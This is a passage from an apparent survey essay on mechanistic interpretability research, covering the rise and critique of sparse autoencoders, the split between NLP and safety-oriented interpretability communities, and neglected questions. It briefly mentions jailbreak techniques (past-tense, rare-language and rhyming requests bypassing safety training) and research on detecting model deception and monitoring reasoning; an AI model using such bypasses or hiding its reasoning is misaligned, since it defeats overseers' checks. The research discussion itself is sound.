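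On real models, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. This is a serious criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that SAE features are random, because training could still change the partly random SAEs. In one version, it could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room to learn a good deal.

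SAEs did badly on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering a model's output. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark partly defend them. They used labelled examples to select and name the SAE features, which brought steering performance close to that of a standard method of retraining models. This weakens the claim that SAEs are poor at steering, but it also gives up some of their original appeal, which was finding features without labels.

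Academics haven't abandoned the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, included one SAE study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to 12 October. They warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve, since a paper written in 2024 counts under 2025 if a conference published it that year. Their advice, which is close to DeepMind's, is to start with a probe when the target is known and to consider an SAE when a reusable list of features would help with discovery or with answering many questions at once.

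Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction has gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he concedes that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and never helped his own research. But he considers them the best attempt so far to find the concepts a model uses, and sees no other way to fully understand its reasoning. He also points out that researchers can add a component for the reconstruction error to a circuit built from SAE features. If that component matters a great deal, they know the SAE has missed something. Anthropic used this approach in its 2025 study of circuits in Claude.

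Others defend the wider ambition. One commenter on DeepMind's programme argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding visible benefits steers people away from such discoveries. DeepMind's team said its members disagreed about this, but thought that researchers already did too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoyed it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects to mixing the two aims: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." That seems too strict, since a correct explanation ought to improve some predictions. But a team that checks for benefits every two weeks will struggle to pursue an idea that needs two years of work.

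### Four explanations for the boom

Courses and fellowships mostly followed the research.

| Period | SAE research | Courses, fellowships and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | A group that included a MATS fellow, and then Anthropic, publish the first results | Nanda's newcomers read an SAE paper that winter |
| 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind scale SAEs up | DeepMind gives away trained SAEs; MATS decides to reduce interpretability's share |
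| Early 2025 | Academics, MATS fellows and DeepMind report negative results | About 23% of MATS fellows work on interpretability |
| September 2025 | Nanda describes incremental SAE work as a fad | His guide still lists using SAEs as an essential skill |
| First half of 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues question the tests; Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs | ARENA still teaches SAEs in January and has added attribution graphs by June |

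The timing best fits an explanation that combines promising early results with the example of leading laboratories. Interest rose after the papers of 2023 and fell after the tests of 2025, so results clearly mattered. But the early evidence alone was too thin to justify so much work. Smith and colleagues thought the large investment made most sense while people could still hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability.

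The laboratories made that hope credible. Anthropic had posed the problem, the largest companies showed that the method worked on their own models, and DeepMind supplied free SAEs to everyone else. The decline followed a similar pattern. Academics and fellows had published negative results by February 2025, but Garriga-Alonso places the turning point at DeepMind's announcement in March. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, also commenting on DeepMind's later programme, blamed the field's "genius worship" of Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's work. But the events of early 2025 were only weeks apart, so we can't tell from the dates how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from DeepMind's endorsement of it.

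Funding is harder to assess, because there seem to be no public figures for SAE research like those for oncogenes. The funders MATS interviewed preferred established directions, which would have favoured an already popular method. But DeepMind's team cited poor results, not a shortage of money, as its reason for turning away from SAEs. Money probably mattered most in determining how much computing power companies could afford.

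The supply of trained newcomers helps explain the number of papers. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single data-centre chip to train each SAE, so a fellow could test a new design within a short project. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and his many enthusiastic young mentees. But MATS probably had about as many interpretability fellows in summer 2026 as in winter 2023–24, and Nanda's fellows had moved on to other topics. The newcomers would apparently have worked on another topic just as readily.

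The supply explanation fits the later academic papers better. Doctoral students can still get free SAEs, published code and standard tests, and work on a thesis lasts longer than a research trend at a company. These conditions could keep SAE research going for years after the laboratories that popularised it have moved on, though some of the recent papers also reflect new uses in speech and images.

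Fellows twice did more than add to the volume of SAE research. One helped write the September 2023 paper, and Kantamneni and Engels produced some of the first careful evidence against SAEs. Even in these cases, the 2023 paper took up a problem that Anthropic had posed, and Kantamneni and Engels worked under Nanda while his DeepMind team was running a similar test.

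## Two communities that study the same language models

When the mechanistic interpretability community took up language models in 2021, other researchers had already been looking inside them for about five years. They worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and many drew on linguistics. The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and many wanted to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. Because both groups study the same models, comparing them can show whether researchers with different backgrounds and motives ask different questions, which a comparison among MATS fellows cannot.

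The main history of the split is *Mechanistic?* (2024), by two participants, Saphra and Wiegreffe. Both had published on NLP interpretability, and they cite some of their own papers among the earlier work.

### From grammar to BlackboxNLP

According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), a fundamental question for NLP researchers was what kind of linguistic information a network captures. English verbs, for example, agree with their subjects even when another noun comes between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". A network that reliably predicts "are" must somehow keep track of the fact that the subject is plural.

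In 2018 the first BlackboxNLP workshop brought these researchers together. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). In the best paper, on verb agreement, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read from a network's internal state whether the subject was singular or plural. When the probe was wrong, they nudged the state towards the right answer, which improved the network's predictions.

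Other speakers tested networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example is the set of all strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Automata theory sorts these languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them, so the tests help show what a network can compute. ARENA's bracket-matching exercise uses a language of this sort.

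The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own track in 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 interpretability papers at the two leading conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the tracks they compared.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts that began in March 2020, when he was at OpenAI. The posts were about image models, which most researchers at the time explained with saliency maps. These maps highlight the pixels that most influenced a model's answer, and doubts about them were growing. Olah has confirmed that he wanted the name to set his study of circuits apart from saliency maps.

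The approach was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers relied much less on saliency and already studied neurons, attention and internal representations. When Olah and his colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where researchers already had similar aims.

By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". These give different answers even in simple cases.

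| Meaning | What counts | An NLP group swaps a neuron's activation and measures the effect | A MATS fellow trains a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any study of a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work by the mechanistic community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

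Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, one of the community's best-known discoveries, are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after ABABA. The stricter definition would exclude them because their discovery does not explain how the model recognises the repetition.

The narrow cultural meaning is the useful one for comparing who enters each community. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by how its lead authors entered the field and whom they are connected with. But this means the two groups differ in contacts, publication venues and funding as well as in earlier training.

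### Separate entrances and separate reading

The careers of Yonatan Belinkov and Neel Nanda illustrate the contrast between the two communities. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on how networks for translation and speech recognition represent language. Nanda graduated from Cambridge, did several research internships and joined Anthropic to work with Olah, according to his introduction on the podcast AXRP (2023). He then left to do independent research and produce materials for newcomers.

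MATS became a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in online chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the safety community opposed publishing it at all because they feared publication would help others make AI more powerful.

An academic could easily miss this work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" alone found 960. Mosbach and colleagues also left forum and company posts out of their citation analysis, though some of the NLP researchers they surveyed mentioned such posts.

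Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability also had gaps in their reading, because popular guides often started with language model papers from 2021 or 2022. ACL's preprint rules, since relaxed, had also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to its conferences. When mechanistic researchers began publishing at other academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that their work presented old ideas as new, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

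### Probes and their missing baselines

NLP researchers had also reinvented probing a few times. Alishahi and colleagues point out that by 2018 researchers were calling it probing, decoding, a diagnostic classifier or an auxiliary task. They had also found a serious problem with it. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman trained probes to identify parts of speech and got quite high accuracy from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. That network still preserved the identity of nearby words, so the probe could learn for itself that "dog" is a noun.

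In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a baseline for how much a probe memorises. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains a second probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe's memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 85% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 10 points, and the 95% is much weaker evidence than it seemed that the network has learned parts of speech.

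Mechanistic researchers later used linear probes to study, among other things, whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Linear probing was an old method, and critics had already objected that a probe can find information the model never uses. The new element was mainly the target, because researchers worried about deception care more than those studying grammar about whether a model represents its own false statements as false.

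In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random sparse autoencoders scored about as well as trained ones. This was much the same warning about baselines that Zhang and Bowman had given eight years earlier, and which had been neglected.

### Activation patching before 2022

In April 2020, a month after Olah's first post on circuits, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 by changing its activations (*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, 2020). They used mediation analysis, a method from causal inference. For example, a drug may give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may also affect their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin, through which the input affects the model's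 output.

After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1, more than 90 times as high. To find out how much of this change passed through one neuron, the researchers kept the nurse sentence but set that neuron to the value it had taken in the other sentence. The neuron's indirect effect is

*indirect effect = (ratio with the neuron changed)/(original ratio) − 1*

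If the change raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the effect would be 1. This is activation patching, essentially as beginners now practise it on sentences about Mary and John. Much of the bias passed through relatively few components.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) also intervened on a network's internal states, but to answer a question from semantics. "Dance" implies "move", while "not move" implies "not dance", so negation reverses the inference. After standard training, BERT, a language model from Google, got only 2.2% of their negated examples right, far worse than guessing, because it behaved as if the word "not" were absent. Further training on negated examples raised its accuracy to 90%. A simple algorithm for the task first stores the relation between the two words, then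 reverses it if the sentence contains "not". The interventions provided evidence that BERT worked in the same way on large subsets of the examples.

The best-known later version came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. They then used these results to change individual facts in the model. They credited Vig's team for the basic intervention, but the noise, the location of the facts and the editing were new. Belinkov co-wrote both papers.

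*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, also acknowledged the precedent, describing its path patching method as a generalisation of Vig's. Path patching changes a component's influence on one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. Wang's team used it to trace the name-completion circuit, which consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. They checked whether the circuit did the task as well as the whole model, whether it left out anything the model used, and whether it contained anything unnecessary. The circuit failed the hardest of these tests. In 2020 Vig and colleagues had measured how much components mattered, and Geiger and colleagues had tested whether BERT followed an algorithm they had written down beforehand. Wang's team added a map of the individual heads that carry out each step.

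The teaching materials omitted the precedents. Nanda's glossary, which many newcomers use, describes activation patching as "a technique introduced in the ROME paper", by Meng and colleagues. Less than a year after the glossary appeared, Nanda co-authored *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which cites both 2020 studies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the technique's other names, including causal mediation analysis. Research papers therefore credited earlier work better than the complaints suggested, but someone who had read only the glossary would have thought the method was two years newer than it was.

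### Sparse codes before sparse autoencoders

NLP researchers had long tried to make representations easier to read by making them sparse, so that only a few entries are active at once. A 2018 method called SPINE did this for word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in older systems. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Trifonov and colleagues presented a similar method for vectors that represent whole sentences.

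The later SAE papers shared the assumption that sparse codes are easier to understand. Their main advance was to take apart the activations of a working transformer, which change with context, and to test the resulting features by altering them and watching the model's output. A word vector can show that "bank" has two meanings, but an SAE might show which one the model is using in a particular sentence. The scale was also new. The charge of rediscovery seems weaker here than in the other two disputes.

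### Is reinvention a waste?

Criticism also came from inside the safety community. In 2023 a researcher who had co-written a survey of interpretability methods accused his colleagues of isolating themselves and renaming other people's ideas. Only one of the survey's 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and only four covered mostly work by the safety community. He had often heard senior people tell beginners to start projects instead of reading widely.

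His main example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 study had already used the word "superposition" for word vectors that combined several meanings. He thought the new vocabulary had cut newcomers off from a large body of useful work.

One reader replied that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable in itself, but didn't explain why. Another thought that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of the examples, and that studying small mechanisms closely can prove useful in ways nobody foresees.

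Superposition is the best example in support of the reply. Whatever the history of the word, the toy model described earlier made a definite prediction about when a layer will represent more features than it has dimensions, and it led directly to work on SAEs. An idea from another field may also be easier to use after someone has rebuilt it for a new purpose. But this is a poor reason to ignore known mistakes, as happened with probing, because a newcomer who rebuilds a tool in a weekend can still take years to discover its faults.

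### Signs of merging since 2024

The two groups now collaborate more. In 2024 the organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a leading machine learning conference included Nanda, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher who worked with Mosbach on the survey. A year later Geiger and David Bau, who had worked on locating facts in language models, co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

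The two communities' vocabularies have also become more similar. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper led by Geiger, proposes treating "activation patch" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", the name his group had used. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, cites both the 2020 work on gender bias and the work on the name-completion circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, introduces probes as a contribution of the NLP and representation-learning communities that can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis.

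Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash eventually led to a productive exchange. But the two communities have not fully merged. In 2024, mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops to BlackboxNLP, even though Belinkov had publicly invited them to submit papers there.

### How much background explains

Researchers' backgrounds seem to have had little effect on their methods. People with quite different training all ended up probing activations, swapping them and looking for sparse features. The most likely reason is that these experiments are easy to run on neural networks.

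The two communities differed more in the questions they asked. In 2024, linguistics and automata theory were still niche but growing interests among mechanistic researchers. They put more effort into circuits, SAEs and how models develop abilities during training, although Biderman and colleagues consider that last subject neglected even now. Some of the difference in questions probably comes from schooling, since someone who has never studied semantics is unlikely to wonder whether BERT reverses an inference under negation.

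But researchers trained in NLP don't necessarily ask linguistic questions. Of the 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey of SAEs in NLP, only eight were mainly about linguistic function, and another seven had it as a secondary topic. The survey was not designed to measure how common each topic is, and its studies come from both communities. Still, the small number suggests that people who adopt a method often adopt the questions it is already used to study. Conversely, Wang's team at Redwood chose to study name completion partly because it was linguistically meaningful.

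Motives explain more than academic background does. When Mosbach and colleagues asked 138 people in NLP about interpretability, 90% valued it for understanding what models can and cannot do, and 66% for explaining models to users. 72% thought it very important for research on bias. A researcher who fears that AI will deceive its makers has a reason to study truth and deception instead, whatever their degree. This is still a selection effect, since ARENA and MATS look for people with such concerns, but it depends more on what entrants care about than on what they studied.

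Separate venues and reading lists best explain the duplicated work. Patching supports this, because research papers kept the credit and a text for beginners left it out. Money and popularity helped spread the label "mechanistic". Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work. Students were keen on it, and NLP researchers increasingly described their own work as mechanistic.

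Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the safety community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, many of its researchers might leave while others carried on. Something like this has begun. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved on from taking models apart piece by piece, while academics still publish about SAEs. This would be expected if motives matter more than training, but university researchers can also take longer to change direction than company teams can.

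## Neglected questions and the people recruited to work on them

Here, a question counts as neglected if informed researchers rate it as important but few people or papers address it. Low numbers alone don't show neglect, because researchers may have correctly judged that nobody can answer the question yet or that the answer would be of little use. In phage research, we know in hindsight that lysogeny was important. Interpretability is too young for hindsight, so we have to rely on experts' opinions and rough counts of people and papers.

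### Measuring importance and activity

For its *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 experts about 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. Each expert rated some of the areas for importance and tractability, and IAPS multiplied the two ratings to get a promise score out of 25. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would score 10, below one rated 4 and 3. Practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theory. The experts also rated eight areas as highly important but doubted that two years and $10 million would achieve much in them, so researchers may have good reason to avoid those areas.

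Most of the other evidence on a subject's importance comes from papers that argue for it, usually written by people who work on it. Support from researchers who don't work on the subject is stronger evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, is helpful because its contributors work on such different subjects. They agreed that the field needs better concepts as well as better tools, and that researchers still have to work out how to apply their methods to particular goals. But they included so many problems that we can't tell which ones they would prioritize.

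The best available count of activity is the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey that sorts papers by research agenda and estimates how many people work on each.

| Agenda | Papers listed | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Learning dynamics | 14 | 10–50 |
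| Structure and geometry of representations | 13 | 10–50 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 1–10 |
| Causal abstraction | 3 | 10–30 |

The agendas that deal with models' internals have about 200 papers in total, 77 of them in sparse coding and reverse engineering. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and their staffing estimates are so loose that learning dynamics might have a tenth as many people as sparse coding, or just as many.

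Other counts depend heavily on what they include. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a database of about 13,000 interpretability papers and blog posts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that searching for the term "mechanistic interpretability" misses researchers who don't use it and picks up papers about mechanisms in other sciences.

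### How mechanisms form during training

Interpretability researchers usually ask why a model gave a particular answer, but Biderman and colleagues want to know why the model developed that behaviour. One of their examples is neurons in image networks that respond to only one kind of object. These seemed like ideal units for interpretability until other researchers found that they made networks perform worse. Later work explained them as remnants of an early stage of training, which someone who examined only the finished network could easily have mistaken for part of the mechanism.

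Understanding training could also help developers notice a harmful tendency as it forms and change the data before the tendency takes hold, instead of trying to suppress it afterwards. Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by whether researchers can first predict a property of the finished model, then redirect training that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Researchers can now routinely predict a model's overall loss, but very little else.

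Timaeus, a research organisation, approaches the problem through singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Jesse Hoogland, one of the organisation's founders, studied physics. Daniel Murfet, another of its leading researchers, was a university mathematician working on algebraic geometry.

Many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, whereas classical statistics assumes that different settings produce different behaviour. Around some solutions, the weights can also vary much more than around others while the loss stays low. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight *w*. A loss of *w*² stays below 0.0001 only while *w* is within 0.01 of zero, but a loss of *w*⁴ stays below 0.0001 while *w* is within 0.1 of zero. The learning coefficient *λ* measures how much the weights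 can vary in this way, with lower values meaning they can vary more. It is ½ for *w*² and ¼ for *w*⁴.

With *n* training examples, the theory ranks solutions by a quantity that is approximately

*F = nL + λ ln n*

where *L* is a solution's average loss. The solution with the lowest *F* is the most probable. Suppose a rough solution has a loss of 0.51 and a *λ* of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a *λ* of 20. The accurate solution wins only when 0.01*n* exceeds 10 ln *n*, at about 9,100 examples. Below that, the rough solution wins because it leaves the weights more room. The preferred solution can therefore change abruptly even though the amount of data grows steadily.

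The theory describes an idealised learner that considers all possible settings at once, whereas real training follows a single path through them. Timaeus therefore has to test whether the theory's predictions hold in practice.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader programme called learning mechanics. The 14 researchers, several of them physicists by training, want a mathematical theory that predicts averages and overall trends, as thermodynamics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own work to physics, and expect the two fields to help each other. Researchers already know the exact rule that changes a network's weights and can record every step, so the difficulty lies in the complexity of the result.

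Like physicists, they begin with cases simple enough to solve. Take a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that multiplies its input by both, and suppose the correct multiplier is *s*. If the weights start out equal and very small, and training reduces half the squared error in tiny steps, the product *u = ab* changes at the rate

*du/dt = 2u(s − u)*

While *u* is close to zero, it changes very slowly, and the network seems to learn nothing. Then *u* rises quickly and levels off at *s*. If *u* starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned after about 3.5 units of time, and a pattern of strength 0.25 after about 11. Under suitable starting conditions, larger networks of this kind learn patterns one after another, strongest first.

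Both theories predict sudden progress, but for different reasons, so a jump during training is weak evidence for either one. Researchers would need to check when the jump happens, or whether *λ* changes as singular learning theory predicts.

The main reason to leave the question alone is urgency, since someone who has to decide whether a finished model is safe to release may need an answer within weeks. Outsiders also rarely get copies of the strongest models from partway through training. Biderman and colleagues accept that developers often need short-term fixes, but point out that these can be brittle. For example, users have got around safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a less common language.

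The question seems neglected in interpretability, where 14 of about 200 papers address it. It is much less neglected in deep learning theory, which has a long history in mathematics and statistical physics. A survey of AI safety would mostly miss that work. Asking the question didn't require a background in physics. Biderman and Saphra came to it from work on language models, and Anthropic's researchers showed in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training. The mathematicians and physicists contributed distinctive ways of answering it.

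### Belief states inside a transformer

SAE researchers look for features without knowing in advance what they should find. With a mathematical theory of representations, they might know what to look for. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded the research organisation Simplex in 2024. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site for financing research projects, Simplex argued that existing interpretability methods lack a principled grounding.

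Of the founders, Riechers trained as a theoretical physicist and Shai comes from neuroscience. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and, according to MATS, more than ten years' experience studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour. They work with computational mechanics, the study of how much of the past a system must remember to predict the future as well as possible. In episode 36 of AXRP (2024), Riechers traced the field to chaos theory and information theory.

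For example, suppose a machine has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.8, or moves to either of the others with probability 0.1 each. It then prints a letter. State 1 prints A with probability 0.8, and B or C with probability 0.1 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can calculate how likely the machine is to be in each state.

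| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, then A | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| B, then A | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

For the fourth row, the observer starts from the beliefs after A and allows for a possible move, which gives 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. The observer then multiplies each number by the chance that its state prints B (0.1, 0.8 and 0.1) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

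Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every new letter moves the point. For suitable machines, plotting the points for all possible strings produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Computational mechanics suggested that a transformer trained only to predict the next letter would arrange its activations in the same pattern.

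Shai, Riechers and their colleagues trained a small transformer on strings from a machine of this kind. They recorded its activations and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view of them that best matched the calculated beliefs. The fractal appeared and sharpened as training went on. Simplex emphasises that its founders had anticipated the pattern, which is unusual in a field where researchers mostly describe what they find.

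They also tested whether a transformer keeps information that it doesn't need for predicting the very next symbol. The second machine printed two random bits, then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched, and then started again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but after a 0 the next two bits will be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they will be 01 or 10. The transformer's activations, taken across all its layers, differed between such cases.

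As with any linear probe, the network may not use the information that the regression found. The training data also came from machines with known rules, whereas nobody knows the hidden states that generate English. A later project partly explained how the network does the calculation. The *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) describes a tension between belief updating, which happens one step at a time, and attention, which reads many earlier positions at once. The team adjusted the equations for ideal prediction to account for this tension, and could then predict the network's attention patterns in detail.

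An engineer might have asked this question too. Some engineers know the mathematics well, because speech recognition long relied on hidden-state models and robots use belief states to estimate where they are. Computer scientists had asked a similar question. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello and found that its activations contained the state of the board, which the network had never seen.

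A programmer who had learned interpretability by patching GPT-2 Small would probably have started by looking for components in the trained model. The Simplex researchers started with the data, calculated what an ideal predictor would have to remember, and then looked inside the network. Someone without a physics background could have asked whether a model tracks hidden states, but predicting the exact geometry probably required knowledge of computational mechanics. Now that someone has posed the problem, engineers can contribute. According to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, the founders' stream can use applicants' strengths in either mathematical modelling or machine learning engineering.

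There are reasons to doubt that more people should join them. Dangerous failures may be narrow, as when a single rhyming sentence bypasses a model's safety training, and a theory of general patterns could easily miss them. It is also unclear how well the approach works on the largest models. In its advertisement for a *Research Scientist*, Simplex lists finding belief states in large language models without supervision as a current project.

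Little research is done in this area, and it depends on few people. Riechers and Shai co-wrote four of the 13 papers listed under *Representation structure and geometry* in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. ARC's related attempt to turn explanations of networks into mathematics had five papers and at most ten people working on it. This is a good candidate for a neglected question, though most of the evidence that it matters comes from people who already study it.

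### What counts as an explanation

Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that a larger sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones. Most people treated this as a problem because they wanted to know which set of features was the real one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is only one. A biologist can explain an animal's movement by its muscles, the cells in those muscles or the molecules in those cells, and the best choice depends on the purpose. If neural networks can also be explained at several levels, searching for a single correct decomposition is a mistake, and feature splitting may be harmless.

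They also object to how researchers use the word "feature", which sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as showing the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. Separating the two makes it easier to ask what gives a direction its content. Suppose a direction becomes active for every cat in a test set. It might represent cats, or anything shaped like a cat. The researcher could show the network a cat-shaped cushion, but if the direction became active, they would still have to decide whether that was a mistake or a sign that it had represented cat-shaped things all along.

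Research on deception has similar problems. Under most accounts of lying, the speaker must believe that the statement is false, so a model's false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. Researchers who build a lie detector therefore need some idea of what it would mean for a model to believe something. Otherwise they may label every false answer as a lie and train a detector that finds errors instead.

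The paper has nine authors. Most are connected with a centre for the philosophy of AI at the University of Copenhagen, and two only with the university's computer science department. They have an obvious stake in the paper's conclusion. But they took all three of their main problems from Sharkey and colleagues' review, so researchers outside philosophy had already recognised that these problems were unsolved.

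Philosophy has contributed at least one practical method, causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The method draws partly on formal philosophical work on causation, and Thomas Icard, who helped develop it, is a philosopher at Stanford. The 2025 count includes only three papers on causal abstraction and has no category for explanation itself, so we can't properly measure activity on the wider question.

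Experimenters might reasonably reply that they can make progress without settling such matters. Google DeepMind's team didn't need a definition of a feature to find that SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar prompts. Pluralism could also become an excuse, because anyone whose decomposition fails a test could say that it serves another purpose. Williams and colleagues limit this risk by judging decompositions on how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which researchers use simple tools on concrete safety problems and look for measurable results.

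The case for more philosophy is strongest where an experiment's result depends on a definition, such as the definition of lying. A few philosophers working closely with experimenters might be enough, and they would need very little computing power. Few such collaborations exist, probably because the usual routes into the field reward code and experiments, although academic philosophers also have their own journals and careers to think about.

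### Methods for reasoning models

In 2025, Nanda called reasoning models neglected. He had no obvious stake in saying so, since his own team had spent the previous year mainly on SAEs. The subject matters because a model can make its most important decision thousands of tokens before its answer.

How neglected research on reasoning was depends on what we count. The 2025 count has 17 papers on monitoring written reasoning, more than on learning dynamics, but these papers study the reasoning as text. Fewer researchers studied what happens inside the network as it reasons. Two of the 13 papers on the geometry of representations did. One looked at how a model checks its own work, and Riechers and Shai co-wrote the other.

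Some researchers had good reasons to wait. Methods built for one generation of models may not work on the next, and companies often keep the raw reasoning of their best models private. Anyone who expected companies to need these methods soon could also assume they would pay for them.

Events since then support that assumption. ARENA added exercises on reasoning in early 2026, and Anthropic's interpretability team now considers it important that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The 2025 count lists staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind under reasoning monitoring, and getting them interested did not require recruiting a new kind of scientist. This question became a higher priority because the models changed and employers needed answers.

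The same may eventually happen with the other three, but companies have less reason to pay for them because they can release a model without knowing how its circuits formed or whether its features are the only correct ones.

### Do newcomers gather on easy problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field of AI alignment as a whole, not just interpretability, attracts people to the wrong questions and keeps them there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks researchers choose easier questions over the hard problems, by which he means the obstacles to controlling AI much more capable than people.

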